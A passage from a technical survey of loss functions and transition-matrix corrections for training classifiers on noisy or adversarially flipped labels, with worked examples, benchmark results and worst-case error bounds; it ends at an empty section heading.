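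| Asymmetric unhinged loss | ((a − p)^b − (a − 1)^b)/b | The same |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy | −log p if p > 1/τ, otherwise log τ + 1 − τp | Symmetric noise, with a limit on the harm |

Symmetric cross-entropy, which Yisen Wang and others proposed in 2019, adds a second term to cross-entropy in which the label and prediction swap roles. This term works out to a multiple of MAE. The mixture trains readily because it keeps a cross-entropy term. With v = 0.5, a label at p = 0.01 still has a pull of 0.50, compared with 0.04 under GCE. The cross-entropy term also leaves the loss with no upper limit. The symmetry proof applies only to the MAE term, so the full loss is not symmetric despite its name.

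How much this helps depends on the number of classes. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' runs with 40% symmetric noise, symmetric cross-entropy scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10, against 69.7% for plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 they scored about the same, at 48.4% and 47.8%. Ou and Zhang's account suggests why. With 100 classes, the MAE part of the loss has almost no effect at the start of training, so the model learns almost entirely from the cross-entropy part.

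Normalization makes any positive loss symmetric. Xingjun Ma and others divided the loss on the training label by the sum of the losses on all k labels, so the normalized losses for the k labels always add up to one. The model can still underfit, now because the divisor grows as the model becomes confident. With ten classes, the divisor of normalized cross-entropy is 23 for an undecided model and 61 for one that gives a label a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly. The pull is therefore strong at first and then fades faster than under cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, Ou and Zhang obtained 29.7% accuracy with this loss.

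Ma and others paired a normalized loss with MAE to repair this. They called a loss active if it only raises the probability of the training label, and passive if it also explicitly lowers the others, and argued that training needs both. Ou and Zhang object that the distinction depends on notation. MAE is active when written as 1 − p but passive when written as the summed distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, though the two forms are proportional. They instead attribute the benefit to timing, because normalized cross-entropy influences training most at the start and MAE does so later. The combination reached 68.3% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-100 labels. A weighted sum of symmetric losses is itself symmetric, so the combination keeps the guarantee under symmetric noise.

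Zhou and colleagues replaced symmetry with a weaker condition. They call a loss asymmetric if, whenever one label is more frequent than any other at an input, the average loss there is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of one. They measure this with the asymmetry ratio r, the smallest possible value of the loss saved by raising one label's probability divided by the loss added by lowering another's by the same amount. If the true label is at least 1/r times as frequent as any other at every input, a sufficiently flexible network with the lowest noisy risk classifies correctly.

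MAE has a ratio of one, so the true label only has to be more frequent than each wrong one, by any margin. GCE has a ratio of zero for every q below one. Its slope is infinite at p = 0, so taking the last bit of probability away from a rare label always increases the overall loss. Asymmetric GCE adds a constant a to p, which makes the slope finite and the ratio (a/(a + 1))^(1−q). With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the true label is 2.25 times as frequent as each wrong one, and at q = 0.5 the theory requires a to be at least 0.25. In Zhou and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a = 0.3 was not robust despite meeting this requirement, and larger values did better.

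A ratio of zero doesn't mean that GCE predicts the wrong class. Minimizing its average at one input gives class i a probability proportional to

(share of labels that name class i)^(1/(1−q)).

At q = 0.7, the exponent is 3.3, so GCE still gives the most frequent label the highest probability, and one that is higher than its share. MAE and the asymmetric losses give that label a probability of 1.

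An asymmetric loss can lose accuracy when the true label has only a narrow majority. On CIFAR-10 with 30% class-conditional noise, the asymmetric unhinged loss reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for cross-entropy. At 40% noise it reached only 56.3%, compared with 74.7% for cross-entropy, although the true label was still the most common in every class. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to underfitting and say they did only limited tuning. Adding normalized cross-entropy to the loss raised accuracy at 40% noise to 79.3%.

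In 2020, Aditya Menon and others showed that the usual gradient clipping, which caps the length of the whole gradient vector, does not in general make training robust to label noise. They proposed partially Huberised cross-entropy, which replaces the steep part of cross-entropy with a straight line. With τ = 10, the loss equals cross-entropy above p = 0.1 and never exceeds 3.3. Below p = 0.1, its pull is ten times that of MAE and falls to 0.1 at p = 0.01, where the pull of cross-entropy is 0.99. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the asymmetry ratio is 1/τ, so the minimizer puts all its probability on a label once that label is τ times as frequent as each of the others.

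### Designs from 2026

Recent work has mostly refined these compromises. Lemire Paquin and colleagues apply their symmetrization to GCE. The result runs from the multi-class unhinged loss at small q to MAE at q = 1, and it is exactly symmetric throughout. The two ends achieve their robustness in opposite ways. MAE reduces the pull of labels that the model finds improbable. The unhinged loss is linear in the raw scores and so has the same pull on every label at all times, which means that correct labels continue to count after the model has learned them. A second new loss, α-MAE, mixes the two directly:

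(1 − α) × (unhinged loss) + α k (1 − p), with α of zero or more.

Like the unhinged loss itself, both need a rule that keeps the scores in range, such as dividing the score vector by its length.

Both losses largely fix the underfitting. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, symmetrized GCE reached 74.6% and α-MAE 74.0%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary GCE and 16.7% for MAE. With 40% symmetric noise, they reached 63.5% and 65.9%, compared with 56.4% for GCE. With 40% class-conditional noise, they scored 41.1% and 42.0%, slightly below cross-entropy at 45.5%. The class-conditional result depends heavily on the training schedule. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant until the final 5% of training, α-MAE rose to 65.0% and cross-entropy only to 49.1%. They also tested the losses on WebVision and on the human labels from Wei and colleagues. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10,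 α-MAE scored 81.3%, the best of the six losses compared.

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, start from statistics. Training with cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the recorded labels and the predicted probabilities. They replace it with the S-divergences, a family with two settings, β and λ. Apart from constants, the loss is proportional to

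(p_1^(1+β) + … + p_k^(1+β)) − ((1 + β)/B) p^B, with B = β − λ(1 − β).

The family includes GCE with q = −λ (at β = 0) and squared error (at β = 1). Jana and Ghosh prove that, as with GCE, the harm from symmetric noise is bounded but not zero. The "adversarial attacks" in their subtitle are small input changes that make a classifier fail on images that look normal to people. The guarantee for labels assumes that they flip uniformly at random.

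*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) also uses "adversarial" to mean changed pixels. It includes a small comparison of older losses on 1,797 images of handwritten digits with 40% symmetric label noise. Symmetric cross-entropy scored 93.6%, GCE 93.4%, an active-passive loss 92.8%, MAE 92.6% and cross-entropy 91.5%. With five runs each and standard deviations of one to two points, the order means little. The gaps may be small because Sarkar stopped each run at its best point on validation data with clean labels, which protects cross-entropy from memorizing wrong labels. A defender may not have clean validation labels.

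The attacker who picks labels is missing from these designs and their tests.

### When flipped labels are the majority in a region

All the damping losses use the model's own probabilities to identify doubtful labels, and an attacker can influence those probabilities through the labels. In the two-class example with an 11% budget, the attacker flips 5,500 of the 10,000 labels in one region. Suppose the network first learns the true rule from the rest of the data, and so gives the true class a probability of 0.9 throughout the region. Correct labels then have p = 0.9 and flipped ones p = 0.1. The table shows the pull of each kind of label multiplied by its share, which is 45% for correct labels and 55% for flipped ones. It also lists the probability that a flexible classifier gives the wrong class when it minimizes the loss.

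| Loss | Pull of the correct labels | Pull of the flipped labels | Final probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.045 | 0.495 | 0.55 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.66 |
| MAE | 0.041 | 0.050 | 1 |

Under all three losses, the network eventually learns the flipped labels in the region. GCE and MAE slow this down, because the difference between the pulls of the flipped and correct labels is about eight times smaller with GCE than with cross-entropy and 50 times smaller with MAE. The network may still classify the region correctly if training stops early enough. With more training, the predicted probability of the wrong class passes 0.5, and each correct label then gets less weight than each flipped one. At the GCE minimum, the 4,500 correct labels keep 47% of the pull they would have under cross-entropy, while the flipped labels keep 75%, so the model ends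 up more confident in the wrong class than it would with cross-entropy.

Truncated GCE makes the outcome all-or-nothing. If the network still gives the true class more than 0.5 at the first check, the threshold removes the 5,500 flipped labels and the attack fails. If the network already gives the flipped class more than 0.5, the threshold removes the 4,500 correct labels instead, and training continues with only wrong labels in that region. An attacker would therefore prefer regions that the network learns early, or where the true rule doesn't carry over well from other examples. The BadLabel attack works on a related principle, choosing flips that leave clean and flipped labels with similar losses.

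These figures come from an idealized region in which the network treats all examples alike, but measurements on real networks show a similar pattern. Ou and Zhang compared the average pull of correct and wrong labels during training on CIFAR-10. With MAE, correct labels had 3.2 to 3.6 times the pull of wrong ones under symmetric noise. The ratio fell to 1.3 with the human labels, whose errors gather on ambiguous images, and to 1.0 with class-conditional noise, where the wrong labels all name one similar class. The loss became less able to separate wrong labels from correct ones as the wrong labels agreed more with each other, even though nobody had chosen them to defeat it.

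GCE removes most of the effect of a small number of flips spread thinly across the data. If an attacker scatters 500 flips over a region of 10,000 examples, 95% of the labels there are still correct, and a network soon gives the true class a high probability. When that probability is 0.99, a flipped label has p = 0.01, and GCE cuts its pull to 4% of what it would be under cross-entropy. This reduction depends only on p, so it is the same whether a careless annotator or an attacker flipped the label. Ou and Zhang observed the effect with 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10. Under the more robust losses, the margins of mislabelled examples fell steadily as the network learned from their correctly labelled neighbours, which further reduced the pull of the mislabelled examples.

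Even this protection depends on when training ends. Once the network has learned the correct labels, their gradients shrink too, and the flipped labels begin to dominate the remaining gradient. On MNIST with symmetric noise and a constant learning rate, Ou and Zhang found that MAE eventually fitted the wrong labels, as cross-entropy did. They also found that raising or lowering the learning rate alone made cross-entropy robust.

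## Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Loss correction uses information about how the labels went wrong, which symmetric and bounded losses do not need. For example, if 30% of trucks are labeled "automobile", training can account for that error rate. The transition matrix T contains these flip probabilities, with one row for each true class.

The running example has two classes of equal size, 0 and 1. Random noise flips 30% of the labels in class 1 to 0 and leaves the labels in class 0 unchanged. The row of T for class 0 is then (1, 0), and the row for class 1 is (0.3, 0.7).

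### Backward correction

In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and others replaced the two-class loss with a combination of losses that equals the loss on the true label, on average over the random flips. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives it as

corrected loss on label y = ((1 − e_z) L(y) − e_y L(z)) / (1 − e_0 − e_1),

where z is the other label, L(y) is the ordinary loss of the prediction on label y, and e_0 and e_1 are the flip rates of the two classes. In the running example, this becomes

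on recorded label 0: L(0)
on recorded label 1: (L(1) − 0.3 L(0)) / 0.7

An example of class 1 is labeled 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Its expected corrected loss is 0.3 L(0) + L(1) − 0.3 L(0) = L(1).

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes and named it backward correction. They collect the losses on all k labels in a vector L and use T⁻¹L in its place. Averaging over the recorded labels multiplies this vector by T, so the expected losses for the k true classes are

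T T⁻¹ L = L.

The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean loss for every classifier and every loss function, so its expected value under class-conditional noise ranks all classifiers in the same order as the clean risk. Unlike the symmetric-loss theorem for such noise, backward correction doesn't require a classifier with zero clean risk.

The true label also does not have to be the most frequent one, so a learner that knows T can use labels that are usually wrong. If 60% of cats are labeled "dog" and 60% of dogs are labeled "cat", the corrected loss for the recorded label "dog" is 3 L(cat) − 2 L(dog), which rewards the network for predicting a cat.

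The minus signs cause trouble in training. If a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 in the running example, the recorded label 1 has a corrected loss of −1.96, and this falls without limit as the probability approaches one. In expectation, the 30% of class 1 with the label 0 offset this, because each has a loss of 4.6. But a deep network can memorize those examples, fit them separately and push the loss on the others towards minus infinity.

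The correction also becomes unstable when T is nearly singular, meaning close to having no inverse. With two classes and symmetric noise at rate η, the corrected loss multiplies the loss on the recorded label by (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) and the loss on the other label by −η/(1 − 2η). These factors are 5.5 and −4.5 at 45% noise, and 25.5 and −24.5 at 49%. The expected loss is still right, but single labels have very large effects on the average over the training set. At 50% noise, the labels carry no information and T has no inverse. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, the matrix for clean labels, before inverting it. This keeps the factors small but assumes less noise than there is.

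### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the predictions. If p_1 to p_k are the network's probabilities for the true classes, T converts them into probabilities for the recorded labels. The loss on a recorded label j is

−log(T_1j p_1 + T_2j p_2 + … + T_kj p_k).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities inside the logarithm match the shares of the recorded labels at each input. Under class-conditional noise, those shares are the true class probabilities multiplied by the transpose of T. If T has an inverse, only the true class probabilities can produce those shares, so noisy and clean data give the same minimizer. Patrini and colleagues point out that this result is weaker than unbiasedness because it concerns only the minimizer. The result also assumes a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

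In the running example, if an image of class 1 carries the label 0 and the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, the loss is 4.6 with cross-entropy and 1.18 with forward correction. The correction reduces the label's pull from 0.99 to 0.02. It does not reduce the pull of a label flipped in the other direction. If an image of class 0 carries the label 1 and the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.01, the pull is 0.99 with or without the correction.

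*Label Noise* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) shows that minimizing GCE amounts to a forward correction in which a fixed non-linear function replaces T. At q = 0.7, that function turns class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into label probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.34, but leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. Using GCE therefore means implicitly assuming that annotators mislabel only ambiguous examples.

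The algebra of loss correction also underlies a kernel correction for support vector machines and some corrected losses for preference-trained language models.

### What the correction achieved with random flips

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections with flips between similar classes. On MNIST, 2s became 7s, 3s became 8s, 7s became 1s, and 5s and 6s were flipped to each other. On CIFAR-10, the flips followed the common recipe, except that cats and dogs were flipped to each other. On CIFAR-100, each class flipped to the next one within a group of five similar classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data at a flip rate of 60% in the affected classes. For the IMDB film reviews, the flip rate was 40% for one sentiment and 5% for the other. The CIFAR figures come from single runs.

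| Data | Cross-entropy | Backward, known T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, known T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.0 | 93.0 | 67.4 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| IMDB | 58.1 | 82.1 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 66.7 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

On CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong, forward correction using the true T came within 0.1 points of cross-entropy trained on clean labels. It beat backward correction on every dataset except IMDB. Patrini and colleagues suspect numerical causes, because the coefficients in the backward loss can differ by orders of magnitude.

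Using an estimated T instead of the true one removed most of the gain on MNIST and all of it on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with a lower flip rate of 20%, forward correction improved accuracy only slightly, from 89.0% with cross-entropy to 89.9% with the true T and 90.1% with the estimate.

Forward correction helped less with real mistakes. Clothing1M contains a million photographs of clothes with unreliable labels, some of which also have clean labels. Patrini and colleagues computed T from 50,000 images with both kinds of label, yet forward correction reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for cross-entropy. One likely reason is that the real mistakes depend on the photograph, as the human errors on CIFAR-10 do, so a single matrix describes them badly.

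### Overfitting with the right matrix

The proofs for both corrections concern expected risk, so they don't rule out a network memorizing a finite training set. Toner and Storkey illustrate this with two separable classes and 40% symmetric noise. With the correct T, a network that predicts the true class with certainty, whatever the recorded label, has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.673. A network that memorizes the recorded labels and predicts each with certainty has a loss of 0.511, so minimizing the training loss favours memorizing.

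Toner and Storkey's remedy is a floor under the loss. When a batch's average loss falls below a value B, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. They set B to the expected loss of an ideal classifier under symmetric noise, which requires knowing only the average flip rate. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the floor raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. It raised plain cross-entropy from 59.9% to 76.0%, slightly above forward correction without a floor. On handwritten characters with flips that depended on the input, the floor made cross-entropy worse but improved the other losses they studied.

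The floor might help against chosen flips in a way that the correction doesn't. In the earlier two-class example, the attacker flips 11% of all labels, all of them in a region that holds 20% of the data. The floor for an 11% flip rate is 0.347. A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.89 everywhere has exactly this loss, wherever the flips are. Fitting the labels in the attacked region as well would lower the loss to 0.138, which is below the floor. A network that learns the true rule first could stop there. However, the floor doesn't guarantee this result, because other classifiers also have a loss of 0.347, including some that are wrong in the region and underconfident elsewhere.

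### Reading T off the noisy labels

Learners rarely know the transition matrix T, and small errors in it can change the inferred class. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which changing two entries, by 2% of the matrix in total, moves the inferred class from the fourth to the third.

The usual way to estimate T relies on anchor points, which are examples that belong to their class with certainty. At any input x, the probability of the recorded label j is

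T_1j P(class 1 at x) + … + T_kj P(class k at x).

At an anchor point of class i, every term except T_ij vanishes, so the noisy-label probabilities there are row i of the matrix. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class i, they find the input where this network gives label i its highest probability, and copy the network's probabilities there into row i. To avoid outliers, they usually take the 97th percentile instead of the maximum. They then train again with the corrected loss.

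This search finds an example of class i only if the label i is more common on class i than on any other class. When 60% of cats and dogs have each other's labels, "cat" is most common on dogs, so the search estimates the row for cats from a picture of a dog. That probably explains much of the gap between known and estimated T in the table. On MNIST, the search fails for 5 and 6, and also for 7, because 60% of the 2s carry the label 7 but only 40% of the 7s do. Errors on three of the ten digits would account for a loss of about 30 points, and forward correction lost 32. On CIFAR-100, the search fails for every class. On IMDB, where no flip rate was above 40%, the drop was 8 points. Patrini and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the combination of high noise and only 500 images per class.

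*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* proposes a method called T-Revision for data without reliable anchor points. It starts from the anchor-point estimate and adds a correction matrix ΔT, which it learns together with the classifier. The training loss multiplies the loss on each recorded label by

(probability that the true class is that label) / (probability that the recorded label is that label),

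where the network supplies the numerator, and T + ΔT turns the network's probabilities into the denominator. A noisy validation set decides when to stop. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, this reached 83.4%, compared with 80.2% for the same weighting without ΔT and 77.9% for forward correction. On Clothing1M, it scored 74.2%, compared with 71.8% for forward correction.

T-Revision still depends on the examples it starts from. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*, a student project by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists poor starting examples among the method's weaknesses, along with negative matrix entries that can make the loss negative and training unstable.

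### Trusted examples

A learner with some clean labels can avoid searching for anchor points. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their method gold loss correction. They train a network on the untrusted labels, apply it to the trusted examples of class i, and average its predicted label probabilities to get row i of T. They then train a new network with forward correction on the untrusted data and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted data.

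Hendrycks and colleagues list data poisoning as a source of corrupted labels and note that it might make most labels wrong, but their tests include no attacker. They flipped labels at random according to a matrix, with the wrong labels spread over all classes, concentrated on one wrong class, or spread over similar classes. In another test, they trained a weak classifier for ten passes on clean data and sampled labels from its predictions, so that the mistakes depended on the image.

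On CIFAR-10 with 5% trusted data and flips to a single wrong class, gold loss correction had an average error of 6.6% over flip rates from 0% to 100%. The average was 38.6% for forward correction with an anchor-point estimate and 53.3% for training without correction. When wrong labels were spread over all classes, the two corrections had nearly the same error, 9.0% and 9.1%. This difference is consistent with the anchor-point search failing when a single wrong label becomes more common than the right one.

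The weak classifier's labels left less error for the correction to remove. They were wrong for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, but training on them without correction gave an error of only 27.1% with 5% trusted data. Gold loss correction lowered this to 21.9%. On CIFAR-100, where 93% of the labels were wrong, it lowered the error from 71.1% to 68.7%.

FasTEN, a later method introduced in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021), recomputes T at each training step from a small clean batch. Its network has one output for true classes and another for recorded labels. FasTEN also replaces a recorded label when the network assigns high probability to another class, and the new T accounts for wrong replacements. It still uses a single matrix for all inputs.

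### The right matrix in the wrong places

The backward proof multiplies T⁻¹ by the matrix of flip probabilities at each input x. Under class-conditional noise, that matrix is T everywhere and the product is the identity. If the flip probabilities vary with x, the expected losses are

T(x) T⁻¹ L,

and they equal L only where T(x) happens to be T. The forward proof relies on the same assumption when it infers the class probabilities at x from the label shares at x. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) accordingly writes the correction with T(x) instead of T. The attacker keeps the class averages and changes T(x).

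With two classes, let s be the share of labels at x that name class 1. In the running example, forward correction makes the network match 0.7 p_1 to s, so its probability for class 1 is s/0.7, up to a maximum of 1. Forward and backward correction both predict class 1 if s is above 35%, halfway between the shares of label 1 that T gives for the two classes (0% and 70%). Without correction, the cut-off is 50%.

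Correction therefore only moves the cut-off. Under symmetric noise, the two shares are η and 1 − η, so the cut-off halfway between them is still 50%. A flexible classifier then makes the same predictions with or without the correction, and an attacker needs the same number of flips.

In this example, an attacker flips the labels of 30% of class 1, which is 15% of all labels, and the learner knows T exactly. The classes are cleanly separable, and the classifier is flexible enough to fit the labels in any region. The table shows how much of class 1 the classifier gets wrong.

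| Placement of the flips | Cross-entropy | With the correct T |
|---|---|---|
| At random over class 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Every label in 30% of class 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Just over 50% of labels in a wider region | 60% | 0% |
| Just over 65% of labels in a region | 46% | 46% |

If the attacker flips every label in a region, no example there is labeled class 1, and the correction changes nothing. But flipping every label uses more flips than necessary. Against plain cross-entropy, the attacker needs to flip just over half of the labels in a region, so the same number of flips captures 0.30/0.50, or 60%, of class 1. The correct T raises the share that must be flipped in a region to 65%, so the attacker captures at most 0.30/0.65, or about 46%.

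Knowing T thus protects 14% of class 1, or 7% of all data. It protects more if the attacker doesn't know the loss is corrected. An attacker who expects cross-entropy and flips 51% of the labels in the region gains nothing against the corrected loss.

Backward correction with cross-entropy has another problem here. In the part of class 1 that the attacker leaves alone, every label is 1, and the corrected loss is negative when the model confidently predicts class 1. Under random flipping, similar inputs labelled 0 would offset this negative loss. Without them, the expected loss has no minimum, and the scores grow as long as training continues. The predictions in that part are correct, but the gradients from it don't shrink toward zero, whereas under uncorrected cross-entropy they would.

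### Flips in the unexpected direction

An attacker may also flip labels that have a flip rate of zero in T. Suppose annotators have mislabelled 30% of class 1 at random, an audit has measured this rate correctly, and an attacker then flips labels in class 0. The 35% cut-off now helps the attacker, who can make the model predict class 1 in a region of class 0 by flipping just over 35% of the labels there. This works because the correction treats a label of 1 as strong evidence and a label of 0 as weak evidence.

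An attacker who can flip 30% of the class 0 labels captures 0.30/0.35, or 86%, of that class, compared with 60% without the correction. In this case, a correction that fits the annotators' mistakes makes the attack more damaging.

The matrix is out of date here because it omits the attacker's flips. Re-estimating it from trusted data would give a flip rate of 30% for both classes. The cut-off would then return to 50% and the captured share to 60%, so an accurate T would only remove the harm the old one added.

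With more than two classes, the attacker can also choose which wrong class to flip labels to. If T only allows class 1 to flip to class 0, the correction doesn't account for flips from class 1 to class 2. The attacker can then make the model predict class 2 in a region of class 1 by flipping just over half of the labels there.

### Spoiling the estimate

The 46% figure assumes that the learner knows T. If the learner instead estimates T from anchor points, an attacker can probably restore the full 60% without flipping more labels. The argument below is derived from the estimation rule, not from an experiment.

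The attacker flips just over half of the labels in 60% of class 1 and leaves the other 40% alone. The clearest examples should be in the untouched part. A network trained on these labels gives label 1 a probability close to one on the clear examples, and the anchor-point search picks those. The estimated row for class 1 is then close to (0, 1), although 30% of the class is mislabelled. The row for class 0 is correct. The estimated T is close to the identity matrix, so the corrected loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy and the cut-off returns to 50%.

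The attacker would find it harder to make the noise look greater than it is. The search selects the inputs where a label is most probable, so a small clean part of a class is enough to reveal a low flip rate. To hide that rate, the attacker would have to flip labels on clear examples throughout the class, which uses up flips that could otherwise change the classifier's predictions directly.

T-Revision would probably not correct the underestimate. If T is the identity, a flexible network can match the observed label proportions everywhere by giving class 1 a probability just under one half in the attacked region. The same network would also fit a noisy validation set with the same flips, so a different matrix would not fit the data better.

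The nearest published test concerns missing anchor points. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* removed the 20% of images in each class with the highest estimated class probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and then added symmetric noise. At 50% noise, forward correction fell from 77.9% to 74.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.7% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100. Some of this drop comes from having less data, since Co-teaching, which selects examples without using T, also fell by 2.4 and 1.3 points. The remainder, about one point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, is a rough measure of the harm from a worse matrix. An attacker would keep the clear examples instead of removing them, but the test does confirm that forward correction's accuracy depends on a few of them.

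Unintentional labeling errors can have the same effect as this attack. When they occur mostly on ambiguous images, an anchor-point estimate would tend to understate the noise.

Trusted data prevent this kind of spoiling if the attacker can't choose or alter them. A random sample of class 1 includes the attacked region in proportion to its size, so the average in gold loss correction is close to the true 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the recorded label is independent of the true label given the input. They prove that this holds whenever the input determines the true class, as it does in the example, even if the attacker knows the true labels.

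In the error bound of Kye and colleagues, the term that depends on the number K of clean examples per class is 2 exp(−2ε²K), where ε is the tolerated error in an entry of T. With an error of 0.1 and 200 examples per class, this term is below 4%. The other terms depend on the network and the size of the noisy dataset.

The average also hides how concentrated the flips are. If the attacked region contains 46% of class 1, about 46 of 100 trusted examples of that class lie in it. A network trained on the recorded labels gives those 46 a probability of about 0.65 for class 0 and gives the others almost none. The learner could detect the concentration by comparing these predictions. Gold loss correction averages them instead, though it also trains on the trusted examples directly.

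### A separate matrix for every input

One repair is to estimate T(x) and apply the correction at each input. Both proofs then hold again, provided the estimate is correct and T(x) is invertible. But noisy labels alone don't determine T(x). If 55% of the labels in a region are 0, the true class could be 0 with a flip rate of 45%, or 1 with a flip rate of 55%.

Researchers therefore add assumptions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, describe earlier methods that assume a ceiling on the flip rates, let the noise depend only on parts of the input, or require additional information. Their own method uses a ceiling η_max below 1. It first trains a network on the noisy labels and keeps the examples where that network gives some label a probability above

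(1 + η_max)/2.

Suppose there are two classes, and class 0 has probability a at some input. The share of labels there that are class 0 is at most a + (1 − a)η_max, even if the noise never flips a label away from class 0. This share can exceed the threshold only if a is above one half. A label that passes the threshold must therefore be the more likely class, as long as no flip rate exceeds η_max and the network's probabilities are accurate. Yang and colleagues train a second network on these selected examples to output a transition matrix for each input, which they use for forward correction.

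An attacker can exceed the ceiling η_max within a region of a class. With η_max set to 30%, the threshold is 65%. If the attacker flips 66% of the labels in a region of class 1, the method selects examples from that region as certain members of class 0. The second network then learns from wrong labels that the method treats as guaranteed correct. By flipping 30% of the labels in class 1, the attacker captures about 45% of the class, roughly as much as against a single correct matrix.

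A higher ceiling makes the selection stricter but leaves fewer examples to learn from. With a ceiling of 90%, the method accepts a label only if its probability is above 95%. If an attacker flips every label in a region, the method still accepts them, but it rejects labels from regions the attacker left alone that have more than 5% random noise.

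## What can be guaranteed when flips are chosen

The proofs for symmetric losses and transition matrices rely on averaging over random flips, so they don't apply when an attacker chooses the flips. Every bounded loss still has a weaker guarantee, because that guarantee depends only on how many labels the attacker changed.

### The bound for a bounded loss

For any classifier, the attack changes at most ρN of the N terms in the average training loss. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, each term changes by at most B, so the average changes by at most ρB.

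Let f_clean be the classifier with the lowest average loss on the true labels, and f_attacked the one with the lowest average loss after the attack. Then

clean loss of f_attacked
≤ attacked loss of f_attacked + ρB
≤ attacked loss of f_clean + ρB
≤ clean loss of f_clean + 2ρB.

The second inequality holds because f_attacked minimizes the loss on the attacked labels. The first and third each use the limit ρB once. No step involves a probability, so the bound holds even if the attacker knows the data, the loss and the learner.

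MAE written as 1 − p has B = 1. If some available classifier has a clean loss of zero, the clean loss of f_attacked is at most 2ρ. Each wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.5, so f_attacked gets at most 4ρ of the examples wrong. That is 20% of the examples for a budget of 5%. At a budget of 25% or more, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

Counting errors directly gives a slightly better bound. The perfect classifier has an attacked loss of ρ, all of it from flipped labels, so f_attacked has an attacked loss of at most ρ. Each error on an example with an unflipped label adds at least 0.5 to the loss, which limits these errors to 2ρ. Even if f_attacked also gets every flipped example wrong, its total error is at most 3ρ.

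Both calculations also apply to other bounded losses. In the table, c is the smallest possible loss for a wrong prediction. The general bound on the error is 2ρB/c, and the direct count gives a bound of ρ(1 + B/c).

| Loss | B | c | General bound | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 1 | 1 | 2ρ | 2ρ |
| Truncated GCE, q = 0.7, t = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2ρ | 2ρ |
| MAE | 1 | 0.5 | 4ρ | 3ρ |
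| GCE, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 5.2ρ | 3.6ρ |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 3.30 | 0.69 | 9.5ρ | 5.8ρ |
| Cross-entropy | No limit | 0.69 | None | None |

Truncated GCE matches the 0–1 loss because, with a threshold of 0.5, every wrong prediction receives the maximum loss. As with the 0–1 loss, training may not find the minimum.

All of these bounds are far weaker than the theorem for uniform noise, which guarantees that MAE keeps its minimizer up to a noise rate of almost 90% with ten classes. But they are not very pessimistic. In the earlier example of concentrated flips, an attacker with a budget of 11% caused an error of 20%, and a slightly larger region would have brought the error close to 2ρ, or 22%.

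The bounds assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss on the attacked labels. If training stops with that loss s above its minimum, the upper bound on the clean loss rises by s. This matters for MAE because training with it can stop far from the minimum on data with many classes.

The bounds apply only to errors on the training inputs. The error rate on new inputs can be higher, though the gap shrinks with more data if the classifiers have limited complexity. A deep network that memorizes all its labels is wrong on only a share ρ of its training inputs, but the argument doesn't limit its errors on other inputs.

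### Cross-entropy and distant inputs

Cross-entropy has no such bound because a single label can cost any amount. Suppose that each input is a number x, and that the learner picks a weight w and predicts the sign of wx. In the training data, 99% of the examples are at x = 1 and 1% at x = 1,000, and the true label of all of them is +1. Any positive w is right everywhere. The attacker flips the labels at x = 1,000, and the average cross-entropy becomes

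0.99 log(1 + exp(−w)) + 0.01 log(1 + exp(1000w)).

The function is convex and its slope at w = 0 is −0.495 + 5, or about 4.5, so its minimum lies at a negative w. There the classifier predicts −1 for every example, which means an attacker with a budget of 1% has caused an error of 100%.

The sigmoid loss, the two-class form of MAE, can't exceed 1 for any flipped label. The average loss is therefore about 0.01 for a large positive w and at least 0.495 for any negative w, so minimizing it still gives the right classifier.

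### Two truths that produce the same labels

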